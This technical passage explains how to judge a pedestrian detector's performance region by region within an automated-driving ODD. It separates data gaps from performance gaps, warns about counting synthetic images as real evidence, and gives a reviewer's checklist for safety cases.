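A poor or uncertain result in one part of the ODD can mean that the system is bad there or that the developer has too little data to know. In 2025, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, connected this distinction to SOTIF. A triggering condition, in their formulation, is a set of inputs for which the model's probability of error exceeds a threshold. They accept the model in a region $o$ of the ODD if

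$$P(s\ge\tau\mid o)\ge1-\alpha,$$

where $s$ is its performance, $\tau$ is the required level and $1-\alpha$ is the required confidence.

Suppose the pedestrian detector has to succeed on at least 95% of images of dense fog at night, with 95% confidence. If every success rate is equally plausible before the test, three possible results lead to different conclusions:

| Images | Failures | Probability that the success rate is at least 95% | Conclusion |
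|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 66% | data gap |
| 60 | 0 | 96% | acceptable |
| 200 | 30 | almost 0% | confirmed performance gap |

Developers can fill a data gap by adding images, but to close a performance gap they must improve the detector or narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Judging each region separately also prevents good results in common conditions from hiding a bad result in a rare one. To limit the number of tests, Moustafa and colleagues suggest testing larger combinations of conditions only where safety depends on them.

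Moustafa and colleagues want to use synthetic test images to find the gaps, which creates a problem for the acceptance rule. If the 20 images in the first row are real, the developer could add 40 augmented ones, and if the detector failed on none of them, it would move to the second row. The calculated probability would rise from 66% to 96%, but it would apply to a set of images in which most of the fog is computed. Only real images should be used to close a data gap unless the developer has checked that real and computed fog are equally hard for the detector. Moustafa and colleagues plan to examine how real and synthetic images differ in appearance, but their paper presents only a concept and reports no experiments.

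To apply such a rule, the developer has to know which images belong to which region. Rabe proposes a formal two-way link between them. The ODD becomes a set of scenarios, each made up of the vehicle, the other moving objects and the environment, and experts exclude impossible combinations. A function then maps each scenario to the images that show it, called its support. The developer can check whether each scenario has any images, whether it has enough, and whether the images are spread across the scenarios without bias. The work is a doctoral plan, and Rabe has not yet evaluated it on public driving data.

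The developer should count real and augmented images separately for each condition. An entry such as "dense fog at night: 0 real images, 1,820 augmented" shows that no real images cover that condition, which a combined total of 1,820 would hide. A reviewer should also be able to trace any failed image to its base photograph, transformation, settings and place in the operational design domain (ODD).

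### A reviewer's checklist

| Subject | What the safety case should contain | Reason to question it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition list | its authors, sources and date, and the conditions they rejected | the list contains only effects that the software could already generate |
| Parameter ranges | a measurement in physical units for each limit, where one exists | severities from 1 to 5 without an explanation |
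| Rejected images | their number for each condition, the faults found and the detector's results on them | reviewers examined only the detector's failures |
| Real reference set | the camera, places, dates and number of separate drives | the developer also used these photographs to adjust the transformation |
| Weights | the source of each frequency, and the failure rate at its lowest and highest plausible values | every condition has the same weight |
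| Independence | the number of base photographs and drives, and proof that training and test images share none | the margin of error treats every altered version as a new test |
| Remaining gaps | conditions without real images, conditions that nobody can simulate, and an estimate of unlisted ones | a coverage figure without the list behind it |
| Runtime monitoring | what the monitor detects, how often it rejects images in each condition and what the vehicle then does | error rates for accepted images only |
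| Field observation | the events that reopen the case, and the person who has to record them | nobody agreed on these events before release |

The developer and the reviewer can agree in advance on which field observations should reopen the safety case. If the case assumes that at most 1% of drives contain an unlisted condition, six such drives among the first 200 should reopen it. If the true share were 1%, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The estimate should also be redone if fog is clearly more frequent than its weight in the calculation, even if the detector has not yet missed anyone.

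The developer should reopen the safety case after changes such as a new camera or windscreen, different image processing, a retrained detector or an extension of the ODD to another country. No count is needed to justify reopening it. After any of these changes, the developer has to repeat the comparison between real and augmented images.
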